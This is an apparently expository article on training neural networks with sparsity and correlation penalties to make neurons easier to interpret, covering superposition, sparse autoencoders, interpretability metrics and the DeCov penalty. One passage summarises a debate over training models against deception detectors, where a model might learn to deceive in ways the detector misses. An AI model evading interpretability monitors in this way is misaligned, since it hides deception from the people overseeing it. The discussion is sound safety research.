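# Sparsity and decorrelation penalties for training interpretable neural networks

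## Why neurons are hard to read, and what a training penalty might change

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training sets so that the function performs a task well. Engineers design the training procedure but not the resulting computation, and nobody can read that computation directly from the trained values. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reconstruct it. Most of its methods analyse networks that are already trained, but a smaller body of work changes the training itself. Researchers add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, or set a hard limit, so that the neurons become less correlated, less connected or active less often. They hope that a person can then follow how the network gets from input to output.

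### Neurons, layers and transformers

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function. Each entry in the resulting list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. A neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, …, and a constant b, called its bias, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b and then applies the nonlinearity. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A weight of zero has the same effect as a missing connection, and a neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the next layer on that input.

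Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every component takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. The residual stream at any layer therefore equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the components have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

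The components come in two main types. Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes a query and a key for every position, compares queries with keys to determine how strongly one position draws on another, and then copies over a weighted mix of a third set of vectors, the values. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies the nonlinearity to each, and maps the result back to the original size. Most transformers also rescale the vector before a component uses it, a step called layer normalisation. This step cancels any uniform shrinkage of the vector, which matters for penalties on activation size.

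A circuit is the subset of neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example "inside a quoted string". Reading a network would be fairly easy if each neuron were monosemantic, meaning it responded to only one feature. Researchers have found some neurons like this in image classifiers, which respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Most neurons there are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Someone who finds that neuron active learns little about the input. The weight between two such neurons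 also has no single meaning, because it connects one mixture of features to another.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, where a direction is a pattern of activation across several neurons. The idea is older, but most later work builds on the simplified account in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

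Three features in two neurons are enough to show how superposition works. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the amounts of red, green and blue as the features. Red is the pair (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). These pairs are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To store a colour, the network adds up the arrows in proportion to the amounts. To recover the amount of red, it multiplies the stored pair entry by entry with the red arrow, adds the products and applies ReLU. It does the same for green and blue. The results below are for colours that are either absent or at full strength.

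| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The stored values can be negative because this toy network applies ReLU only when it recovers the colours. When one colour is present, recovery is exact, because each arrow has a dot product of −1/2 with each of the other two and ReLU sets the negative results to zero. When two are present, the network recovers the right pair at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, so white has the same stored values as black. The scheme therefore works only if the three features rarely occur together. It also makes both neurons hard to read, because neuron 1 takes the value −0.5 for both green and blue, and neuron 2 responds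 to both with opposite signs.

Larger networks can represent more active features at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that with d neurons, n features and well-spread directions, this kind of readout identifies the active features with high probability if their expected number is at most on the order of d/log n. If the guarantee must hold for every possible combination of active features, even the best-spread directions allow only about √d of them at once.

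Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learned such arrangements on their own. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network was trained to compress the features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct them. In one case, there were five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

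Elhage and colleagues explain the shift as a balance between two terms in the loss, a measure of the network's error. Representing one more feature lowers the loss, and interference between overlapping features raises it. In a purely linear network, the interference always raises the loss more than the extra feature lowers it, so superposition never reduces the loss overall. ReLU changes the balance because negative overlap adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, which happens more often when features are sparser.

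A further experiment by the same team used ReLU neurons in the hidden layer, as an MLP does, and trained the network to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were always present, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was present in one input in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several minor ones. These neurons looked monosemantic in their strongest activations but not in their weaker ones, so a person who inspects only the strongest examples can easily misclassify them.

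The nonlinearity also makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons, because ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its vectors and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the outputs. We therefore have no particular reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything.

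All this evidence comes from small networks on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say that how much of it generalises to real networks is very unclear. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. If large models behave the same way, removing the pressure to share neurons would not be enough to give each neuron one meaning.

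### Decoding a network afterwards, or training it to be readable

The most common response to superposition is to leave the network unchanged and train a separate one, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to decode it. The SAE takes a vector of activations h from one place in the original network. Its encoder turns h into a longer vector z whose entries are mostly zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero entry of z. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of z, and λ is the weight on that sum. Researchers then study the entries of z instead of the neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, many of these entries are substantially more monosemantic than neurons.

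An SAE has the large practical advantage of leaving the original network's performance intact, but its features are not parts of the network. An analyst has to guess how many features there are and work backwards from them to the neurons and weights that do the computing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) add in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits found this way may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the network's true mechanism. An SAE is also trained after the network, so it cannot change how much superposition the network has.

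The alternative is to intervene during training. This is easy in the toy networks, where Elhage and colleagues report that a penalty on the sum of absolute activations in the hidden layer removes superposition but raises the loss. They interpret the effect as cutting off features below a certain importance. A real language model, however, can hold facts about people who turn up in fewer than one token in a million, and superposition may be what makes room for them. Without it, the model would need many more neurons or would have to forget a good deal. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt at the first option, using many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Gao and colleagues, who carried out that work, expect such models to be very inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, but value them as objects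 of study.

### What a penalty adds to training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a task loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token. A penalty adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. When λ is zero, training is ordinary. As λ grows, the penalty falls and the network becomes less accurate on the task.

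The form of the penalty matters as well as its strength. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville compare two forms in a simplified case in their textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*. A penalty on the squares of the weights shrinks each weight by a proportion, so a nonzero weight stays nonzero. An L1 penalty, on the sum of their absolute values, pulls equally hard on weights of any size, so it moves large weights towards zero by a fixed amount and sets small ones to exactly zero. L1 terms are therefore common when the goal is sparsity, meaning many exact zeros.

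A researcher can also impose a hard limit, for instance by resetting the weights after every training step to keep them within it. The researcher then knows the result in advance, but cannot tell from λ how many zeros a penalty will produce. According to the textbook chapter, penalties on the size of weights can also trap training in poor solutions where some neurons have such small weights that they contribute almost nothing. A hard limit avoids this because it does not constantly pull the weights towards zero.

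Researchers have aimed penalties and limits at correlation, at activity and at connections, with a different hope in each case.

A correlation penalty grows when the activations of two neurons rise and fall together across inputs. The hope is that neurons that do not duplicate each other will learn different features. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay that argues for this kind of training, predicts that such penalties will counter superposition directly.

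An activity penalty increases the training loss when neurons are not at zero. If only a few neurons are active on an input, a person has fewer to examine, and features have fewer chances to interfere with one another.

A connection penalty raises the training loss for nonzero weights. If a neuron takes input from only a few others and sends output to only a few, the network has less room to spread one feature over many neurons, and a person tracing a computation has fewer paths to follow.

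Activation sparsity and weight sparsity are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. A neuron with two incoming connections may be active on every input, while one with ten thousand may be active on one input in a million if its bias is negative enough. Gao and colleagues set the two separately. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights and 1 in 4 activations are nonzero. The two can still affect each other, and the same team found that sparser weights led to sparser activations in the residual stream. Both differ from feature sparsity in the toy experiments, which is a property of the data, so no penalty on the network changes it. Superposition benefits a network only when features are sparse in this sense.

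None of these penalties measures whether a person can understand the network. Every experiment with them therefore has to test whether the penalty produces structure that a person can read, and whether the network can satisfy the penalty without becoming readable.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are already an example of the second problem. An SAE could lower its L1 term by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate, without changing the reconstructed vector or setting any entry to zero. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions.

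The colour example also shows that polysemantic neurons can be uncorrelated. Suppose each input shows exactly one of the three colours, each equally often. Neuron 1 then takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and neuron 2 takes 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Both average to zero, and so does their product, so their correlation and any penalty on it are zero. The neurons are still not independent, since neuron 2 is always 0 when neuron 1 is 1.

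## Deciding how success will be measured

Researchers need measures other than the penalty itself to tell whether a network trained with it is easier to interpret than an ordinary one, because training lowers the penalty directly. Most of these measures score one neuron at a time, and a few score a whole circuit. All of them can improve for reasons unrelated to interpretability, so it is safer to choose the measure and the comparison network before training, when nobody knows which choice would make the result look better.

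### Scoring one neuron at a time

Entropy is the cheapest measure. The researcher sorts inputs into categories, say code, news, fiction and letters, and records the neuron's average activation in each. Dividing each average by their total gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The entropy, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where a share of zero contributes nothing. The calculation needs activations that are zero or positive, as they are after ReLU.

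| Share in code | News | Fiction | Letters | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score depends heavily on the categories. A neuron that fires on text inside quotation marks might fire equally in all four categories and score 2 bits, although it responds to a single feature. A neuron that responds to both loop counters and licence notices scores 0, because both occur in code. A neuron that fires once in the whole dataset also scores 0, so researchers need to count dead neurons separately.

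In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) use much finer categories, one for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Their models keep only the 64 largest entries of the hidden state in every layer except the last two. In 24-layer models, token entropy was between 6 and 7 throughout the sparse layers. In an ordinary model, it was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers and 8 to 9 near the output. However, the "neurons" here are entries of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis in an ordinary transformer. We would therefore expect high entropy there, which makes the baseline easy to beat.

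The same team also tried to measure whether a neuron's preferred tokens are related in meaning. They computed the similarity of every pair of those tokens, sorted the similarities into bins and calculated the entropy of the distribution across bins. They read low entropy as a sign of coherent meaning. But a set of tokens that are all about equally unrelated would also have low entropy, since most of the similarities would fall in the same bin.

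Automated interpretation scores need no categories. One language model describes the neuron and another predicts its activations from the description. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives a version of the procedure, which OpenAI introduced:

1. Record the neuron's activations on a large set of text fragments and rescale them to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
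2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, with the value at each token, and ask it for an explanation.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five random ones, and ask it to predict the value at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual values. This is the score, and a correlation of 1 is perfect.

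OpenAI's researchers scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in this way. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), only about 1,000 reached 0.8. A high score shows only that a neuron can be described, and the description can be a list, so "city names or date formats" might predict a polysemantic neuron very well. The procedure also takes the explanation and half the test from strong activations, where the partly polysemantic neurons studied by Elhage and colleagues looked most monosemantic.

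Two variants that need less compute replace the predicted values with yes-or-no predictions. In detection, the scoring model classifies whether a text activates the neuron. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that fit the explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends using both, because an explanation that identifies the right tokens but omits their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

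These scores have a serious weakness, which is that a rule can score well while ignoring the explanation, as Chen (2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. In the public fuzzing data for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small, the strongest activation is usually at the centre of the text. A rule that answers yes whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and assuming random positions for the marks on negative examples lowered the rule's score to 0.880.

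Simulation scoring also has a shortcut, which ignores the explanations. OpenAI's data list each neuron's most strongly activating texts first, and a rule that predicts activity on the first five reached a correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so the figure is optimistic. The explanations do carry some information, because on texts cut at random points, one scoring model reached 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule next to every score.

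Individual scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same SAE features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. The simulation score's reliability was about zero in both models when a new random sample of example texts was drawn. Rewording the explanations mattered much less, with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.93. Averages over many features were steadier, though the mean simulation score in the smaller model still ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the text collection. A comparison between a penalised and an ordinary network should therefore use averages over many neurons and the same procedure for both.

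A person can also read the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether they have something in common. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* for a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that matches verbs to their subjects. The automatic description of one neuron's positive activations began "words indicating qualities or categories", but the human readers saw plural nouns in several languages. Another neuron was negative on English plural subjects and, less cleanly, positive on what seemed to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms.

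Human readers can catch things that automatic descriptions miss, but they are slow and can be biased towards the network they hope will do better. A fair comparison would mix neurons from both networks, hide which network each came from, and include weak activations as well as strong ones.

The remaining measure in this group is indirect. The researcher trains an SAE on the finished network and measures how well it can rebuild the activations with a fixed number of active entries. If features overlap less, the SAE should make a smaller error. The researcher divides the squared error by the variance of the activations, because halving all the activations would otherwise cut the error to a quarter. The rescaled error can still mislead if the penalised network has stopped representing rare features, because that also makes its activations easier to rebuild.

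In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, both the reconstruction measures and the automated interpretation scores were similar to those from trained transformers. A copy of the network with random weights is therefore a useful control for either measure.

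### Counting the parts of a circuit

Neuron scores don't measure the connections between neurons, so a network of perfectly monosemantic neurons could still have connections too complicated to follow. Circuit size measures this complexity. The researcher picks a task, removes as much of the network as possible without ruining performance on it, and counts what remains.

Gao and colleagues count edges, which they define as nonzero entries in the weight matrices. Their main measure is the geometric mean of edge counts across a set of hand-written tasks. A single large circuit affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. For example, for circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary mean is 370.

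Two circuit sizes are comparable only if both circuits perform the task equally well and come from the same method. Size also depends on the unit counted. In the same network and on the same tasks, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they counted MLP neurons than when they counted entries of the MLP's output vector. They suggest this is because only the neurons have a privileged basis. A small circuit is also of little use unless the network relies on it, and checking that requires separate tests of faithfulness.

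A training penalty can change circuit measures without improving neuron scores. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a penalty that gathers related neurons into spatial clusters. In tests on 20 classes with three training runs, the clusters had a concentrated effect on the output, but individual neurons did not become more monosemantic. Someone who looked only at neuron scores would have concluded that the penalty had no effect.

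### Choosing the network to compare with

When a penalty makes a network less accurate, the drop in accuracy can itself make the network look simpler, because a worse network may represent fewer features. Researchers can control for this with a loss-matched baseline, which is a network trained without the penalty that has the same task loss as the penalised one. They can get one by training a smaller network or by stopping training early.

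Takahashi and colleagues compared their 24-layer sparse models with ordinary models of the same depth, which were clearly better. With a hidden size of 1,024, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 14.96 for the sparse model and 11.76 for the ordinary one. An ordinary eight-layer model in their results had a perplexity of 14.67 and would have been a much closer match. Without an entropy comparison at similar loss, we cannot tell how much of the drop in entropy came from the sparsity and how much from the weaker model.

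The comparison should also control for width. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that wider layers are more monosemantic, so a penalised network with extra neurons should be compared with an ordinary network of the same width. A single baseline often cannot match the penalised network on both loss and width. A smaller network with the same loss has the wrong width, and a full-width network stopped early to match the loss may differ from a fully trained one in other ways, so it is better to report both. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) partly addresses this by varying width and the number of active neurons separately and including a version with no limit on activity.

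Whether a method counts as a success can also depend on how much compute it uses. In the 2022 toy experiments, steering training toward a different solution made models more monosemantic without increasing loss. The researchers then hoped that sparse weights would make wide layers practical, but the sparse networks performed significantly worse at comparable compute.

Every comparison needs several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data. If two runs of the same method differ by as much as the penalised and ordinary networks do, there is no evidence that the penalty has an effect. Testing a single value of λ, the strength of the penalty, also reveals little, so researchers should report task loss and readability together over a range of values.

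### Ordinary neurons are a strong baseline

The baseline may be more readable than researchers have assumed. Much work on SAEs starts from the belief that single neurons are a poor unit for describing a circuit. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject–verb agreement, where a model is given a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" and has to assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has".

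They used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to this preference, and kept only the neurons with the largest contributions. They then replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages and tested the network on 40 new pairs. In a good circuit, the kept neurons preserve the preference on their own, and removing them destroys it.

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when the team estimated contributions with Integrated Gradients, a common method. The gap closed when the team switched to RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing contributions. About 200 neurons then met both conditions almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four versions of the task. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. Nobody had trained any of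 these models with a sparsity or correlation penalty.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different test. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP's computation using sparse features. The test measured how well a single neuron and a single transcoder feature each separated the classes in 113 classification tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neurons matched or beat transcoder features in all eight models, scoring 0.856 against 0.845 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.851 against 0.780 in Gemma 2 2B. These scores don't prove that the neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron that separates two classes well can still respond to unrelated things elsewhere.

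To show that a penalty produces smaller circuits, a researcher has to compare the penalised network's circuits with circuits of neurons in an ordinary network. Comparing them only with SAE circuits is not enough, because the SAE may offer no advantage over the neurons it was trained on. The researcher also has to find the ordinary network's circuits with the best method available. Otherwise the penalised network's circuits can appear smaller only because the search found ordinary circuits that were larger than necessary.

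Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness on the agreement tasks. When they asked a related model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. A penalty could improve on these results by reducing the number of edges, or by making the neurons easier to understand without reducing their number.

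### Selective neurons as a goal

If the aim is neurons with one meaning each, it seems natural to reward selectivity directly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tried this in image classifiers, and also tried the opposite. For each neuron, they calculated

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has an index of 0.5. One that responds equally to every class has 0, and one that responds to a single class has 1.

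They then trained networks to minimise

classification loss − α × mean SI

so that a positive α encouraged selectivity and a negative α discouraged it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

Discouraging selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

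Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet18, the drop was significant at even the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%.

The networks with low selectivity might have kept their selective signals but spread them over combinations of neurons, which the index would miss. To check, Leavitt and Morcos first compared networks using a method that ignores rotations and other invertible linear changes. Low-selectivity networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another. The two differences should have been similar if the penalty had only rotated the signals. They also searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. Its selectivity fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. Most of the network had therefore lost selectivity, though neither test rules out signals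 hidden in nonlinear combinations.

These results show that a network can work well without the class-selective neurons that look most meaningful to a person, and can work badly when training forces it to have more of them. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and they do not show that monosemantic neurons are harmful. A neuron that detects curves is monosemantic, but it has a low selectivity index because it responds to many classes. A rise in selectivity is weak evidence that a network is easier to interpret unless tests also show that the selective neurons matter to its computation.

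### When the measure becomes the target

Leavitt and Morcos had to run those checks because they had trained on their own measure. Many researchers worry about this practice more broadly. A measure of readability is informative because it usually correlates with readability. Once a network is trained to improve the measure, its score may improve without the network becoming more readable, so the score is no longer evidence of readability.

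Safety researchers have debated this mostly for detectors, tools that look inside a model for signs of problems such as deception. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Neel Nanda says the main concern is losing interpretability as a test set. If developers train a model until the detector finds nothing, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may deceive in a way the detector misses. One commenter on the post adds that developers who train only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals, but if they also train on the internals, they have no further check left.

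Nanda replies that internals are a broad category, and one tool can fail while others still work. He also argues that training tends to take the easiest route, so the detector needs only modest robustness if it is easier for the model to change its behaviour than to evade the detector. He is more worried about retraining the detector repeatedly during training, which might gradually remove anything detectable. He presents these as guesses that need testing, and doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a test set.

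These penalties also do not target any particular content, which is a good reply to the fear that they will encourage concealment. Training against a deception detector rewards a model for representing deception differently. A penalty on correlations or connections applies to every feature alike, so it provides no specific reward for hiding one of them. If the penalty does make the network clearer, it may also make later detection easier.

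The penalised quantity, and measures close to it, cannot show on their own that a network has become more interpretable. After training with a correlation penalty, low correlation shows only that the training worked. An activity penalty can lower a neuron's entropy by silencing its weaker responses, even if the remaining responses are to unrelated inputs. A researcher who trains 50 networks and keeps the one with the best automated interpretation score has also selected for that score, even though it never appeared in the loss. The final comparison should use at least one measure that played no part in training or in the choice of λ, on tasks set aside beforehand.

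## Penalising correlation between neurons

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) proposed a simple correlation penalty, DeCov, in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*. They wanted to reduce overfitting, where a network performs much better on its training data than on new data. Only later did researchers hope that such penalties would also make neurons easier to interpret.

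### The covariance penalty

DeCov uses the activations of one layer over a batch, the set of examples a network processes between two updates of its weights. Let N be the number of examples, hᵢⁿ the activation of neuron i on example n, and μᵢ that neuron's average over the batch. The covariance of neurons i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ (hᵢⁿ − μᵢ)(hⱼⁿ − μⱼ)

and the penalty is half the sum of the squared covariances between different neurons:

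DeCov = ½ Σ Cᵢⱼ², over all i ≠ j

The sum includes each pair twice, as (i, j) and (j, i), so halving it leaves one squared covariance per pair. Here is the calculation for two neurons and four examples.

| Example | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus its average | Neuron 2 minus its average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
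| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The products average 1, so the covariance and the penalty are both 1. Training can lower the penalty by reducing neuron 1's activation on example 4, where neuron 2 is above its average, and raising it on example 1, where neuron 2 is below its average. On examples 2 and 3, neuron 2 is at its average, so the penalty puts no pressure on neuron 1. In a larger layer, the pressure on a neuron is summed over all the others, each weighted by its covariance with that neuron and by its distance from its own average. Cogswell and colleagues infer that a specialised feature, such as one for a cat's ear, will have little effect on other specialised features, because it stays near its average on most images.

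Cogswell and colleagues left each neuron's variance (its covariance with itself) out of the penalty because they saw no reason to keep activations within a small range. Leaving it out made little difference in small networks but made training more stable in larger ones.

The penalty reduced overfitting. On CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, it raised test accuracy from 75.2% to 79.7% and cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 24.8 to 9.1 percentage points, averaged over four runs. The team chose λ by trying a range of values, and the best value differed between datasets. They did not measure how readable individual neurons were, so these results are not evidence about interpretability.

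### Small batches, scale and weight vectors

The number of pairs of neurons grows with the square of the layer's width. A layer with 1,536 neurons has about 1.2 million pairs, and training has to estimate all their covariances from one batch at a time.

These estimates are noisy. If two neurons are independent and each has variance 1, their true covariance is zero, but the squared estimate over N independent examples averages (N − 1)/N², or about 1/N. For N = 32, that is only 0.03 per pair, but it adds up to a penalty of about 36,000 over the layer. The penalty cannot reach zero on such a batch unless most neurons stay constant, because at most 31 varying neurons can be exactly uncorrelated over 32 examples. The penalty therefore partly trains the network to remove correlations that appear in a batch only by chance.

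Language models have more data per batch, since every token supplies a list of activations. But tokens from the same text resemble one another, so a thousand of them are less informative than a thousand independent examples. Rare features remain a problem at any practical batch size. If two features each occur once in a million tokens, most batches contain neither, so the estimated covariance of their neurons is a poor measure of how the features are related.

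Covariance also depends on scale. Doubling every activation in the table would multiply the covariance by 4 and the penalty by 16, although the neurons would be no more redundant than before. The correlation, which divides the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances, would stay at 0.71. A covariance penalty therefore falls mostly on neurons with large activations, and a network can reduce it by shrinking those activations. Shrinking them does not reduce a penalty on correlation, but that penalty is unstable for neurons that almost never activate. Their variances are close to zero, so one chance activation can change the correlation a great deal.

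Another approach is to penalise the weights, making the weight vectors of different neurons orthogonal (at right angles). This takes less computation, needs no data and has no batch noise. *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) describes a related technique that starts training from already decorrelated weights.

However, orthogonal weights do not guarantee uncorrelated activations. Suppose a layer has two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.6. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each neuron copies one input, so the neurons also have correlation 0.6. The second neuron would be uncorrelated with the first only if its weights were proportional to (−0.6, 1), which is not orthogonal to (1, 0). The two penalties agree for weighted sums only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A nonlinearity such as ReLU can then change the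 correlations.

### Zero correlation allows any rotation

Even a perfect estimate of the covariances would leave a deeper problem. Let a and b be independent features with equal variance, and suppose two neurons compute

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The covariance of u and v is half the variance of a minus half the variance of b, which is zero because the two variances are equal. The penalty is therefore the same as for two neurons that represent a and b separately, although u and v each respond to both features. If a stands for quoted speech and b for mentions of animals, u rises with either one, while v rises with quoted speech and falls with mentions of animals. Unless the features follow a normal distribution, u and v also have a dependence that covariance does not measure.

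The same argument works for any number of neurons. Whitened activations have been rescaled and recombined so that every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0, which makes their covariance matrix the identity matrix I. If R is a rotation, the covariance matrix of the rotated activations is R I Rᵀ, which is also I, so the penalty is zero for every rotation. In a layer of d neurons, a rotation has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, one for each pair of neurons, and the penalty does not constrain any of them.

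The task loss may not favour neurons that match features either, because the next layer's weights can adjust to undo the rotation, as in the residual stream. Only something else, such as the nonlinearity, can then favour such neurons.

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar lists of activations. If the training objective depends only on similarities or distances between these lists, rotating an optimal solution produces another optimal solution. The objective therefore doesn't favour solutions in which single entries have a meaning. The covariance penalty allows such rotations only after whitening, since rotating neurons with unequal variances generally makes them correlated. But a network can equalise those variances by rescaling its neurons.

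### How far ReLU limits the rotations

ReLU outputs are never negative, which rules out many rotations. In the example above, v is negative whenever b is larger than a. ReLU would replace those values with zero, and the network would lose information.

*Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Plumbley, 2002) shows when the original features can be recovered from observed signals that are weighted sums of them. The features must be independent and nonnegative, and each must be able to take values arbitrarily close to zero. Under these conditions, after the signals are whitened, a rotation recovers the features, apart from their order and scale, if and only if all the rotated values are nonnegative. *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search* uses this result to search for such a rotation.

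We can see why by plotting each input as a point, with feature a on the horizontal axis and feature b on the vertical one. No point lies below or to the left of the origin, but some lie very close to each axis, because either feature can be near zero while the other is large. A slight rotation moves some of these points across an axis, which makes one of their values negative.

A neuron can avoid this restriction by using its bias. If a and b range from 0 to 1, the network can use

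u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b + 1)/√2

Neither value is ever negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. Adding a constant does not affect covariance, so the penalty is still zero, and the next layer can recover a and b exactly. Plumbley's theorem does not cover this case because it does not allow an added constant. The mixed neuron v is zero only when a is 0 and b is 1, so it is active on almost every input. A limit on activity, unlike a correlation penalty, would discourage it.

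Other conditions of the theorem are also doubtful in language models. The theorem assumes that features are independent and that the whitened signals are enough to recover every feature. Such recovery is impossible in general if a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Many models also replace ReLU with smoother functions that let through slightly negative values.

According to *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026), experiments with images suggest that requiring nonnegative values in contrastive learning aligns individual entries with groups of related images, but features that many images share still interfere with the result.

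### Features that are correlated in the data

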